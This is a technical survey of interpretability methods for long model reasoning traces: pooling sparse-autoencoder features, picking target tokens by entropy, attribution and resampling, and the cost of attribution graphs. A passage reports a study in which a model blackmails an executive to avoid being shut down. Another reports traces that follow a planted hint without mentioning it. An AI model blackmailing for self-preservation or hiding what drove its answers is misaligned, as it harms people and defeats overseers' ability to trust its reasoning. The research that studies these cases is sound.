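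A dictionary trained on single tokens handles averages badly, so an analyst who wants to average first would do better with one trained on averages. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, a per-token SAE for the chat model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct had a squared error of 16% of the activations' squared length on single tokens and 36% on averages over a chat turn. An SAE trained on the averages had an error of 10%.

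### Published comparisons on short text

The same paper compares pooling rules on 2,000 chat turns that the SAEs had not seen in training. The researchers summarised each turn by 128 features at one layer, choosing the per-token features with the highest summed or maximum activation over the turn. They then asked a language model to use the feature descriptions to pick the matching text out of ten. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with the maximum, 87.0% with the sum and 73.9% with the turn-averaged SAE. The nine wrong texts were random turns from other conversations, so the test was fairly easy, and telling apart two sentences in the same proof would be harder.

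The ranking reversed when the researchers asked how completely the features described a turn's topic, style, tone and purpose. The judge preferred the turn-averaged features to the maximum in 79.7% of direct comparisons. In one hand-picked example, a reply wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had a feature for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle, while the per-token features covered digits and numerical reasoning but not the mistake.

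It remains unclear whether an analyst with an ordinary dictionary should summarise features by their maximum or their sum. In pairwise comparisons of completeness, the maximum won 67.0% on average and the sum won 60.2%, but the sum came out ahead in a ranking of all five methods at once and on a measure based on text similarity. The judging is also fragile. When the researchers wrote the beginning of the judge's answer, its preference for turn-averaged features over the others fell to chance.

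In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested pooled features as text embeddings, vectors that place similar texts close together. They trained SAEs on one layer of the open model Qwen3.5-9B-Base. For the token-level SAEs, they averaged the features over a passage of up to 512 tokens. For the chunk-level SAEs, they averaged the activations before applying the SAE. Each test used a passage to search 749 candidates for another from the same document that shared very few words with it. The right passage was in the top five 64.1% of the time with the best token-level SAE and 77.0% with a chunk-level SAE.

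Averaging first doesn't explain all of this gain, because the best SAE was trained to predict the average of a neighbouring passage rather than rebuild its own input. When Wang and colleagues classified recent scientific papers by the field of their nearest neighbours, that SAE was right 77.4% of the time, compared with 74.5% for averaged features from an ordinary token-level SAE and 73.6% for a chunk-level SAE that rebuilt its own input. For sorting texts by topic, averaging an ordinary SAE's features seems to work about as well as training a new SAE on averages.

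The chunk-level SAEs also received each passage without any preceding text. In a trace, the activations of sentence 300 depend on the 299 sentences before it, and it is not yet known how well such a dictionary describes those activations.

### Published comparisons on long text

The clearest evidence on how length affects pooling comes from probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained the probes mostly on short prompts and tested some of them on requests buried in large amounts of code. Ordinary prompts in the long test averaged over 900,000 tokens. The probes score each token and pool the scores, so an analyst summarising features faces the same choice of pooling method.

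| How the probe pools token scores | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Weighted mean with learned weights | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Same weighted mean, with long prompts in training | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Maximum of a running average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Sum of several maxima, each with its own learned scoring | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Maximum over 10-token windows of the weighted mean in each | 3.03% | 1.23% |

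The mean missed nearly every attack because a short request barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens, and Kramár and colleagues had set the alarm threshold on short prompts. Maxima caught nearly every attack, but a high score by accident is more likely in a long prompt. A version that summed 20 maxima caught every attack but also raised false alarms on 82.14% of ordinary long prompts. Results for some maximum-based probes also varied widely between training runs, so the exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

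Adding long prompts to the training data fixed the weighted mean but made training take 22 times more compute. Averaging within short windows and then taking the maximum worked almost as well without the extra compute. The equivalent for sparse features is to average over each sentence and take the highest sentence average in the trace. A feature that stays at 1 for one sentence scores 1 this way and 0.0025 under a whole-trace mean. The one-token spike of 12 drops to 0.48, so this rule suits sustained features better than brief ones.

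The example trace is about 90 times shorter than those prompts, but it can dilute a signal just as badly, since one sentence in 400 makes up 0.25% of it. However, the probes learned from labelled examples, whereas an SAE feature may not match the concept the analyst is looking for.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* has the only comparison of pooled sparse features on texts longer than 10,000 tokens. It covers two documents chosen from about 50, a 26,920-token investment report and a 30,023-token research paper on drawing grass in computer graphics. The researchers summed the per-token features over each document. For the graphics paper, the resulting list included deep learning and programming but not computer graphics, which the turn-averaged SAE identified. Two hand-picked documents are weak evidence, and neither was generated by a model while reasoning.

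### Where studies of reasoning look

Studies that apply sparse dictionaries to written reasoning have used almost every summary described so far, but mostly haven't compared them. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* averaged activations over each sentence. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) averaged them over each example and trained a small SAE on the result, with 256 features for GPT-2 Medium, an older model. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) treated each of its SAE's decoder directions as a candidate reasoning behaviour, so behaviours did not have to be labelled beforehand. Chen and colleagues read a single token from the prompt, so their results describe how a prompt prepares the model to reason, not the reasoning itself.

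Yang and colleagues trained two versions of a classifier on token-level SAE features to predict properties of reasoning steps in mathematics problems. One version used only the features of the step's last token, and the other used a small transformer to combine the features of every token in the step.

| Predicting | Always guessing the commoner label | Last token | All tokens combined |
|---|---|---|---|
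| Whether a step is correct, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.49% | 72.44% | 74.38% |
| Whether a step is correct, MATH-500 (competition problems) | 70.65% | 86.79% | 86.88% |
| Whether a step follows from earlier ones, MATH-500 | 55.06% | 60.56% | 67.43% |

The last token was nearly as good as the whole step for predicting whether the step was correct, but clearly worse for predicting whether it followed from the earlier steps. The gap may be smaller if a plain maximum or mean summarises the whole step, since a trained transformer can probably extract more than either.

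Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, found a difference in the same direction using probes on raw activations in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes on the average over a step detected wrong steps slightly better than probes on the last token. But the probes on averages scored only 53 to 56, where 50 is chance, so this is weak evidence about which position holds more information.

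Yang and colleagues also built a step-level SAE, which describes a whole reasoning step with one sparse vector. It predicted whether a step followed from earlier ones better than the pooled token features did, at up to 76.56%, but was no better at predicting correctness on MATH-500. Its encoder is a separate small model that learns to summarise the text of a step, so its features can describe what the step says. They can't show how the model that wrote the trace produced the step, because they aren't taken from that model's activations.

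Choosing positions by keyword can miss reasoning steps that don't contain the keyword. An analyst interested in backtracking, where a model abandons one approach and tries another, might sample every "wait". Wang and colleagues picked the best single feature for backtracking in each SAE, then tested these features on passages rewritten to keep the backtracking but remove the cue words. The feature from a chunk-level SAE detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while those from the two token-level SAEs each detected under 5%. An analyst who samples at cue words, or searches with a token-level feature that responds to them, would miss most backtracking that lacks them. The test used one feature at a time, though, and Yang and colleagues' results on MATH-500 suggest that many token-level features together can carry information about a step that no single one does.

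None of these studies tests a pooling or sampling rule on generated reasoning traces of around 10,000 tokens. They use either shorter texts or long documents and prompts that people or pipelines put together. An analyst relying on a summary at that length should first compare it with the full features on a few traces.

### Which summary suits which question

| What to keep | Size | Search | Comparison | Explanation |
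|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, its position and the count, top 64 features per layer | 6.6 MB | Best of the summaries, if the analyst reads the hits | Needs correction for length | Points to tokens worth examining |
| Mean, top 64 per layer | 4.9 MB | Misses brief features | Good for topic and style | Describes the step but not its cause |
| Last token of each sentence | 4.9 MB | Misses most brief features | Fair, if splitting is consistent | Useful only if the cause is at a sentence end |
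| Random 5% of tokens | 6.1 MB | Misses rare features | Best for frequencies | Unsuitable |
| Every active feature | 123 MB | Complete | Complete | Needed for a full graph |

The maximum suits search because missing a feature is worse than a false alarm, which the analyst can dismiss by reading the sentence. The top-64 cut matters when the analyst doesn't yet know what to search for. A search for one known feature doesn't need it, because storing that feature's value on every token takes only 20 KB per trace at 16 bits.

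The main risk in comparing traces is that a feature's maximum activation tends to be higher in longer ones. A feature that fires by chance on one token in 10,000 appears at least once in 63% of traces with 10,000 tokens and in 39% of traces with 5,000. The analyst can avoid this by comparing the share of tokens on which the feature is active, or by sampling the same number of tokens from every trace.

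No summary is enough to explain an output, because the cause may lie at a skipped position or in weak features that a top-64 list leaves out. A sentence-level summary can still narrow 400 sentences down to a few for which the analyst then recomputes the full features.

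## Choosing which tokens to explain

An attribution graph explains one output token, so the example trace has 10,000 possible targets. Most of them aren't worth a graph, because they finish a word, copy a number from the line above or choose between phrasings that mean the same thing. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so an analyst will probably need several targets for each question. The table lists ways to find useful targets and the work each takes on the example trace.

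| Method | What it scores | Work for the example trace |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability and entropy | Tokens | None beyond the replay |
| A feature of interest firing | Tokens | None once the features are on disk |
| Attention towards each sentence | Sentences | One pass that also records attention weights |
| Attribution from a span of output | Tokens | Probably under a minute |
| Blocking attention to each sentence | Pairs of sentences | 400 passes, about 2 minutes |
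| Asking a language model how steps relate | Pairs of steps | Up to 79,800 short queries |
| Resampling 100 times from each sentence | Sentences | 200 million generated tokens |

### Token probability and entropy

The replay gives the model's probability for every possible next token at every position. Two numbers summarise each position: the probability of the token the model actually wrote, and the entropy of the whole distribution,

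H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 bit when it is split evenly between two tokens. Both numbers together take up 40 KB for the trace.

High entropy marks a place where the trace could have continued differently, but the difference is often only between "So" and "Therefore". Entropy is therefore better for discarding tokens than for choosing them. If 80% of the tokens in a 10,000-token trace had near-zero entropy, for example, an analyst interested in the model's decisions could set those aside and have 2,000 left. But the analyst may also want to explain a low-entropy token, such as a wrong digit in a sum that the model wrote with 99% confidence.

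### Where a feature fires

An analyst who already has a feature in mind can look up the tokens where it is active. The average feature is active on about five tokens of the trace, and a feature active on 1% of tokens gives 100 candidates. The analyst can shorten the list by taking only the strongest activation in each sentence, which the pooled summaries already record.

However, the token where a feature fires is often the wrong one to explain. The "rabbit" features, for example, show their effect in a graph for the word "rabbit", a line after they fire. A graph for the token right after the firing might not include them. The analyst has to read on and find the word that the feature seems to promote.

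### Attribution from a span of output

When the analyst knows which output needs explaining, such as the final answer, token attribution can score each earlier token by how much it influenced that output, without using any features. High-scoring tokens in the reasoning are candidates for attribution graphs.

Most attribution methods explain one target token at a time. Explaining a span of M tokens in a text of N tokens this way takes about M × N comparisons between vectors of thousands of numbers. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents FlashTrace, a method that explains the whole span at once.

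FlashTrace needs a rule for how much one contribution matters. In each layer, a token's new vector y is a sum of parts, such as its old vector and whatever attention copied from other tokens. The score of a part z is

proximity(z, y) = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖)

where ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values of y's entries. If y is (4, −2) and z is (3, 0), then ‖y‖ is 6 and ‖y − z‖ is 3, so z scores 3. A part that points away from y scores zero. This rule comes from an earlier method called ALTI, which is also the basis of Information Flow Routes (IFR), a method that explains one token at a time.

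The saving is possible because an attention head's contribution from token j to token i is an attention weight times a vector v that depends only on j. Suppose three target tokens attend to token j with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. A token-by-token method builds and scores three separate contributions. FlashTrace adds the weights to get 0.6, multiplies v by that once, and compares the result with the sum of the three target vectors. It still has to add up M × N weights, but each is a single number instead of a vector.

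On a long trace, most of the score lands on the reasoning just before the answer, which says little about where the answer came from. Pan and colleagues found that the reasoning took roughly 80% to over 90% of the score as it grew longer. FlashTrace deals with this by repeating the calculation:

1. It attributes the final answer to all earlier tokens.
2. It takes the reasoning tokens as a new target span, weighting each by its score from the previous pass, and attributes that span to the text before it.
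3. It adds the prompt's scores from both passes, after multiplying those from the second pass by the share of the first pass's score that went to the reasoning.

For example, if the first pass attributes 10% to the prompt and 90% to the reasoning, and the second attributes 60% of the reasoning's share to the prompt, the prompt ends up with 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60, or 64%. The analyst can add more passes, but Pan and colleagues used one repeat in their main experiments.

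The FlashTrace paper compares its method with seven others, including IFR, two based on gradients and three that alter or remove parts of the input. The tasks were retrieving facts planted in long text, following chains of variable assignments, answering questions that need several documents, solving competition mathematics problems and writing Python code. The reported speed-up of over 130 times is relative to IFR, the fastest of the other methods, on a span of 5,000 generated tokens after a 100-token input. FlashTrace took under 20 seconds and IFR over 38 minutes on five Nvidia A800 GPUs. For a span of 10,000 tokens, IFR would take about four times as long, or two and a half hours, and FlashTrace perhaps 40 seconds.

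Adding the target tokens together loses some accuracy. On MoreHopQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, Pan and colleagues compared FlashTrace with an exhaustive version that attributes every reasoning token separately. FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds per example and the exhaustive version took 11.2, but FlashTrace did 10% worse on one measure of accuracy and 6% worse on another. Both measures are based on how fast the probability of the model's original response falls when the prompt tokens that a method ranks highest are masked.

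The accuracy tests used much shorter texts than the speed test. The retrieval and variable-tracking results come from contexts of 1,024 tokens, and when the researchers grouped examples by reasoning length, the longest group started at only 400 tokens. The evidence for the repeated pass is also weak. On MoreHopQA, the two error scores (lower is better) were 0.127 and 0.209 without it and 0.128 and 0.205 with it. The scores barely changed, though Pan and colleagues call this a significant improvement. On a ten-step chain of variables, FlashTrace recovered 51% of the relevant text and IFR recovered 16%. The repeated pass may explain the difference, but they didn't test that task without it.

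Nobody has directly checked the scores on reasoning tokens, which an analyst would use to choose targets. Every accuracy test evaluated only the ranking of tokens in the prompt. The reasoning-token scores are probably reasonable, since the second pass depends on them.

### Resampling from each sentence

A more direct way to find out whether a sentence matters is to remove it and have the model write the rest of the trace again. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. For each sentence, the procedure is:

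1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model finish it 100 times.
2. Cut it just after the sentence and let the model finish it 100 times.
3. In the first set, drop every continuation that begins with a sentence of nearly the same meaning as the original. A separate embedding model judges the similarity.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

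The continuations cut after one sentence are also the ones cut before the next, so the design needs only 100 per sentence.

By this measure, sentences that state a plan or express doubt, including those where the model backtracks, mattered more than sentences that carry out calculations. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same shape as the example model. In their worked example, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has (the correct answer is 19). It first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, and its expected accuracy declines. In sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal, and its expected accuracy rises sharply.

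The resampled sentences can also show which token to explain. Bogdan and colleagues list five alternatives to sentence 13, all starting with "Let me". Three of them continue with "try converting the". Of these, the two with "number" as the next word led to the right answer, and the one with "first", as in "the first few digits", led to a wrong one. Five samples are weak evidence, but the word after "converting the" looks like a much better target than the first word of the sentence.

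On the example trace, the design generates 100 continuations for each of 400 sentences, averaging 5,000 tokens per continuation, or 200 million tokens in total. The average trace in *Thought Anchors* needs about 30 million, because the total depends on both the number of sentences and the length of the text that follows them. At 16 billion operations per token, generating 200 million tokens would take 1.8 hours on the example GPU at full speed. Text generation usually runs well below full speed, and at an assumed 5,000 tokens a second the job would take 11 hours.

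Fewer resamples quickly make the results too noisy. If the model is right half the time, its measured accuracy over 100 continuations has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The filter for similar sentences discards about half of one set on average, which raises the standard error of the difference between the two sets to about 9 points. A sentence that changes accuracy by 10 points is therefore hard to tell from one that has no effect. With ten resamples, even a 30-point effect could be noise.

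The analyst could use fewer tokens by first resampling from every twentieth sentence, which takes 10 million tokens, and then examining only the stretches where the distribution of answers changes. Examining two such stretches in full adds 19 million, which brings the total to about a seventh of the original number. This would miss two changes within the same stretch that cancel out. In *Thought Branches*, a follow-up to *Thought Anchors*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) name compute as the main limitation of resampling and expect that choosing positions strategically would reduce the compute needed.

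The researchers tried another design for a question about many traces. An 8-billion-parameter model decided whether to interview a job applicant, and they generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé. They resampled only once from each sentence, then grouped similar sentences and averaged the effect within each group. For traces as long as the example, resampling 100 traces once per sentence takes the same 200 million tokens as resampling one trace 100 times per sentence. This design estimates the effect of a kind of sentence, such as one calling the applicant overqualified, but gives almost no information about any single sentence in one trace.

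An approach that takes much less compute is to interrupt the trace after each sentence and force the model to answer immediately. At about ten tokens per answer, sampling 100 answers after each of 400 sentences takes 400,000 tokens. But the model often can't answer until it has done the calculation, so this method assigns importance to the calculation and not to the plan that led to it. In the base-16 example, it failed to identify sentence 13 as important.

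### Attention-based measures and how far they agree

Bogdan and colleagues also propose two measures that use the model's attention and generate no new text. The simpler one relies on "receiver heads", attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. To find them, they averaged each head's attention weights over every pair of sentences, calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four later, and kept the heads whose attention was most unevenly spread. For the example trace, the averaged weights take about 330 MB and the full weights would take 205 GB, so the analyst should average each layer before processing the next.

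These heads appear to matter for reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter model answered 64% of a set of problems correctly. Disabling the 512 strongest receiver heads reduced this to 28%, while disabling 512 other heads in the same layers reduced it to 37%. Disabling 128 heads had no clear effect. The scores also depend on position, because a late sentence competes with more earlier text for attention. An analyst working on a 400-sentence trace should probably compare each sentence only with others nearby.

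The second measure blocks all attention to one sentence and records how much the model's predictions change at every later token. This shows which later sentences depend on the blocked one. It takes one pass per sentence, about two minutes in total. Blocking a sentence creates a situation that did not occur in training, so some of the change may be unrelated to the sentence's content.

The table gives the rank correlations between the measures, averaged over the 20 traces. A value of 1 means two measures rank sentences identically, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

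| Measures compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 |
| Blocked attention and resampling | 0.20 |
| Blocked attention and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |
| Receiver heads and blocked attention | 0.19 |

Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations between blocked attention and resampling substantial, since resampling is noisy and the two measures capture partly different things. Blocked attention estimates a sentence's direct effect on a later one, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences between. The researchers describe the correlation between receiver heads and resampling as weak to moderate. Blocked attention and receiver heads both correlated positively with resampling in nearly every trace. But a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ranks, so the top ten sentences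 by one measure will mostly differ from the top ten by another. Blocked attention and receiver heads take less compute than resampling and can suggest which sentences to explain, but they can't replace it.

### Graphs over text instead of features

A graph can show the blocked-attention scores, with sentences as nodes and the strongest effects between them as edges. In the base-16 trace, the edges connect the sentence expressing doubt about the 20-bit answer to the later one with the 19-bit result, and then to the one containing the explanation for the discrepancy. The graph doesn't identify the features involved, but it covers the whole trace and a person can read it in minutes. The sentence-level method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* also connects pieces of text, although Pan and colleagues describe it as slow on long contexts.

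CoT2Graph derives its edges from the meaning of the text, without using the internals of the model that wrote it. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) split each trace into steps at words such as "However" and "Therefore". They then gave pairs of steps to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which labelled the relation between them, for example as inference, background or repetition, and rated its strength from 0 to 10. Finally, they merged steps that repeat each other.

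On 545 traces averaging 62 steps, labelling took 2.28 minutes per trace on a consumer GPU, the Nvidia RTX 3090. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of steps, from 1,891 for 62 steps to 79,800 for 400. If each pair took the same time, the 400-step example trace would take 96 minutes. The measured time grew more slowly, roughly as the number of steps to the power 1.31, which gives 26 minutes. The researchers estimate that an H100 would be about 19 times faster, but they didn't test one. Bogdan and colleagues avoided processing pairs separately by giving GPT-4o the full trace in one prompt and asking which earlier sentences each sentence depends on.

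The graphs carry some information about reasoning quality. For one 7-billion-parameter model on graduate-level science questions, a classifier given only the graph's structure predicted whether the final answer was correct with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for one given only the trace's length. The classifier relied most on early planning steps in correct traces, and more on middle steps that combine many earlier lines of reasoning in incorrect ones. Those middle steps are plausible targets for an attribution graph, but Banfi and colleagues caution that the classifier's reliance on them doesn't show that they caused the errors. A similar classifier correctly identified only about 8% of the individual steps that contained mistakes.

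The labels seem fairly reliable. In a sample of 95 edges, Llama's labels matched the majority label from two people and another AI model 85% of the time. But a correct label only shows how two steps relate in the text. If the model wrote a justification after it had already reached an answer, the graph will still show the answer following from the justification.

### What sentence scores miss

Redundant sentences can each look unimportant. In the base-16 trace, the model calculates that the number is 419,430 in decimal and later repeats the whole calculation as a check. Removing the check leaves the first calculation in place, and without the first calculation the model may do it later. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully handle steps with several sufficient causes.

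When the model writes removed content again, Macar and colleagues cut the text where it reappears and resample, repeating until the content stays away. The number of rounds this takes is the sentence's "resilience", and they calculate the sentence's importance only from continuations where the content never returns. They tested this on a scenario in which a model reading company emails learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Under ordinary resampling, all types of sentence seemed about equally important to whether the model resorted to blackmail. When they counted only continuations without the removed content, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out as important, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect and disappeared after one to four rounds.

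Each extra round generates more text, so the example trace could require several times 200 million tokens. The method also removes only content that appears after the cut. If the model states a result in sentence 33 and confirms it in sentence 59, the confirmation will still look unimportant.

A model's answer can also depend on something that its output never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions along with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they selected a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt with no hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible, so no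 sentence in such a trace would stand out in a ranking by importance. Across all their traces, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint, and methods that score sentences cannot score a backtracking sentence that the model never wrote.

An analyst who suspects a particular part of the prompt can replay the trace without it and compare each token's probability in the two runs. This takes a third of a second, and the tokens whose probability falls most are good targets for a graph. The method only helps with influences the analyst already suspects.

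Sentences that contain calculations usually get low importance scores because, when one is removed, the plan before it leads the model to do the same calculation again. If the question is how the model got a wrong digit, that digit is still the token to explain, even if its sentence has a low score.

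## Computing one attribution graph over ten thousand tokens

A full attribution graph for a chosen target token takes one backward pass through the model for every active feature before that token. For a 20-token prompt, this takes about a second. If the target is the last token of the example trace, it takes up to 89 H100-hours with a CLT that has 100 active features per token, and up to 1,800 with per-layer transcoders. These upper estimates come from the constants given earlier, and the true figures could be many times lower. Even a full graph does not explain attention, and it stops at error nodes.

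### The calculation step by step

A backward pass runs the model's operations in reverse. It starts from one number and calculates how much that number would change if each earlier number in the model changed slightly. Training uses backward passes to adjust a model's weights, and attribution uses them to find which earlier numbers contributed to a target.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set out the procedure, which they used to study how models plan a word ahead:

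1. Run the model on the text before the target token, and save the activations and active features.
2. Replace each MLP block's output with the transcoder's reconstruction plus the error vector.
3. Treat the attention patterns, the normalisation factors (the model's internal rescaling) and the feature activations as constants.
4. Pick a target node and place its input vector in the residual stream at the point where the node reads. A feature's input vector is its row of the encoder. An output logit's is the direction that raises that token's score relative to the average token.
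5. Run a backward pass from that point, which carries the vector back through earlier layers and positions.
6. At every earlier node, multiply the vector that arrives by what the node writes, and add up the products. The result is the weight of the edge from that node to the target.
7. Return to step 4 with the next target node.

Step 3 makes the result exact for the rewritten model. In a normal model, a small change can shift the attention weights or the rescaling, so its effect depends on the rest of the computation. With the attention weights and rescaling held constant, the model only adds vectors and multiplies them by fixed matrices, so the contributions to a target add up without interacting. Treating feature activations as constants also stops the backward pass at each feature, so an edge measures only the direct effect of one node on another.

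Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe an earlier method that set each active feature to zero in turn and reran the model, which took one forward pass per feature. Gradient-based approximations were faster but less accurate. With transcoders and frozen attention, one backward pass gives the exact weights of all the edges into a target.

### The weight of one edge

For a cross-layer transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues define the weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t as

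A(s→t) = a(s) × Σ d(s, m)ᵀ J(m) e(t)

where the sum runs over every layer m from the source's layer up to the one just before the target's.

| Symbol | Meaning | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| a(s) | activation of the source feature | one number |
| d(s, m) | decoder vector that the source writes to the MLP output of layer m | 4,096 numbers |
| J(m) | frozen Jacobian, which links the residual stream at the source's position after layer m to the residual stream where the target reads | 4,096 × 4,096 |
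| e(t) | encoder vector of the target | 4,096 numbers |

A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes with each input. The frozen Jacobian adds up every route from source to target through the residual stream and the attention heads. A route that stays in the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, while a route through an attention head multiplies it by the head's attention weight and by a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies. The sum excludes routes through other features because those features have their own edges.

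For a per-layer transcoder, the sum has only one term (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026, *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*). For example, suppose the residual stream has two numbers, the source has an activation of 3 and a decoder vector of (2, 0), and the target's encoder vector is (1, 4). A single attention head connects the two positions with a weight of 0.5 and copies vectors unchanged. The backward pass turns the target's encoder vector into (0.5, 2) at the source. The dot product of this vector with (2, 0) is 1, and multiplying by the activation gives an edge weight of 3.

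The backward pass computes the product J(m) e(t) directly, for all layers and positions at once, so the analyst never has to build the matrix J. Each edge then takes a few thousand multiplications per decoder vector. Even with a million source nodes, these multiplications add about 0.1% to the work of a full backward pass on the example trace.

### Why the work grows with the square of the length

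Ameisen and colleagues write that the cost of a graph is linear in the number of active features and that the backward passes account for most of it. Both the number of passes and the work in each pass depend on the length of the text. If T is the number of tokens, n the number of active features per token and c the work of a backward pass per token, then

total work = (n × T) × (c × T) = n × c × T²

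Doubling the length doubles the number of nodes and also doubles the work per node, so the total goes up fourfold.

In the example model, c is about 16 billion operations, the same as for the forward pass, because attribution needs gradients for the activations but not the weights. One pass over the full trace takes 0.32 seconds. The table gives results for a CLT with 100 active features per token across all layers and for per-layer transcoders with 64 active features per token in each of 32 layers. The edge table has a row and a column for every feature node, with 4 bytes per entry.

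| | 20 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT: feature nodes | 2,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| CLT: GPU time | 1.3 seconds | 53 minutes | 89 hours |
| CLT: edge table | 16 MB | 40 GB | 4 TB |
| Per-layer: feature nodes | 41,000 | 2 million | 20.5 million |
| Per-layer: GPU time | 26 seconds | 18 hours | 1,820 hours |
| Per-layer: edge table | 6.7 GB | 17 TB | 1,700 TB |

About three quarters of each edge table is empty. An edge can only go to a later layer, which rules out about half of the pairs, and it can't go to an earlier position, which rules out about half of the rest. Storing only the possible edges would reduce the CLT's 4 TB to about 1 TB. The table leaves out error nodes and token embeddings, which are sources but never targets. The trace has 320,000 error nodes, one per token per layer, and 10,000 embeddings. They need no backward passes but would add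 about a third more columns.

Per-layer transcoders take about 20 times as much GPU time as the CLT because they have 20 times as many active features. The comparison is sensitive to the figure of 100 active features per token for the CLT, which is close to the 88 that Ameisen and colleagues measured for their 18-layer model. With the 360 active features per token of Zhuo and colleagues' CLT, the full graph would take 320 H100-hours to compute and its edge table would occupy 52 TB.

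The target token's position affects the computation time just as much. A graph for token 5,000 covers half the text and takes a quarter as long as one for token 10,000. A graph for token 500 takes about 13 minutes with the CLT.

### Why the true figure should be lower

The backward passes skip much of the model, so the 89-hour estimate, which is based on full passes, is too high. Gradients stop at the MLP blocks, which hold about 80% of the weights in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Because attention is frozen, the passes also skip the matrices that determine where each head looks. They still use the matrices that determine what a head copies, which make up about 10% of a layer's weights. They also still move information between positions, which at 10,000 tokens takes about as much work as applying those matrices. Each pass therefore takes about a sixth of the work of a full pass, which reduces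 the total to 15 hours.

Many passes can also be shorter. A feature at token 2,000 in layer 5 depends only on the first 2,000 tokens and the first few layers. If the analyst groups targets by position and layer and skips the tokens and layers that can't affect them, the total falls to about three hours. This assumes the GPU runs at its full rate, which it won't. Draye and colleagues' training run, described earlier, took nearly seven times as long as the same kind of calculation would estimate. The constants therefore give a range of roughly 3 to 89 H100-hours for the CLT and 60 to 1,800 for per-layer transcoders.

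The work of moving information between positions grows with the square of the length within a single pass, so it grows with the cube over a whole graph. At 10,000 tokens, this work is already about half of a frozen pass. The square rule will therefore underestimate the growth for traces much longer than the example.

Memory is a separate constraint, because the 205 GB of attention patterns is more than twice the memory of an H100. The analyst has to recompute the patterns one layer at a time, at 6.4 GB per layer. GPUs are efficient only when they process many targets at once, but a batch of 256 passes over the full trace needs 21 GB for the gradients at a single layer. A smaller batch would need less memory but would probably run more slowly.

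The full edge table can be reused for several graphs. Because later text doesn't affect a token's activations, the edges between earlier features are the same whichever later token is being explained. Once the table is computed, the analyst can add a new target with one backward pass for each output logit, or about a third of a second. Finding the important paths then requires reading the table again, which takes about an hour for 4 TB at 1 GB a second.

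This reuse matters because each graph treats the text as given. Suppose the model writes "17" at token 3,000 and uses the number again at token 9,000. A graph for the later token may trace back to the embedding of the earlier "17" and end there. Explaining why the model wrote "17" in the first place requires a second graph, with token 3,000 as its target. The full table lets us compute that second graph with almost no extra computation, but a reduced graph of the kind discussed in the next section doesn't.

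### Measured limits of the available tools

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues implemented the method in the open-source library circuit-tracer. They have tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and up to 40 GB for larger models. The library is designed to run with the whole model on one GPU. It keeps the transcoders' decoders on disk and loads them only when needed, so the transcoders add little to the GPU memory the model uses.

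Hanna and colleagues note that the number of active features grows with the input, which slows attribution and makes the edge table "prohibitively large". The library therefore lets the user limit how many nodes it attributes from. The *circuit-tracer* entry in PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes and a default batch of 256 backward passes. In the example trace, 7,500 nodes would be 0.75% of the CLT's million active features and 0.04% of the 20.5 million for per-layer transcoders. The library will therefore run on longer inputs than a full graph would allow, but it returns only a small part of the graph.

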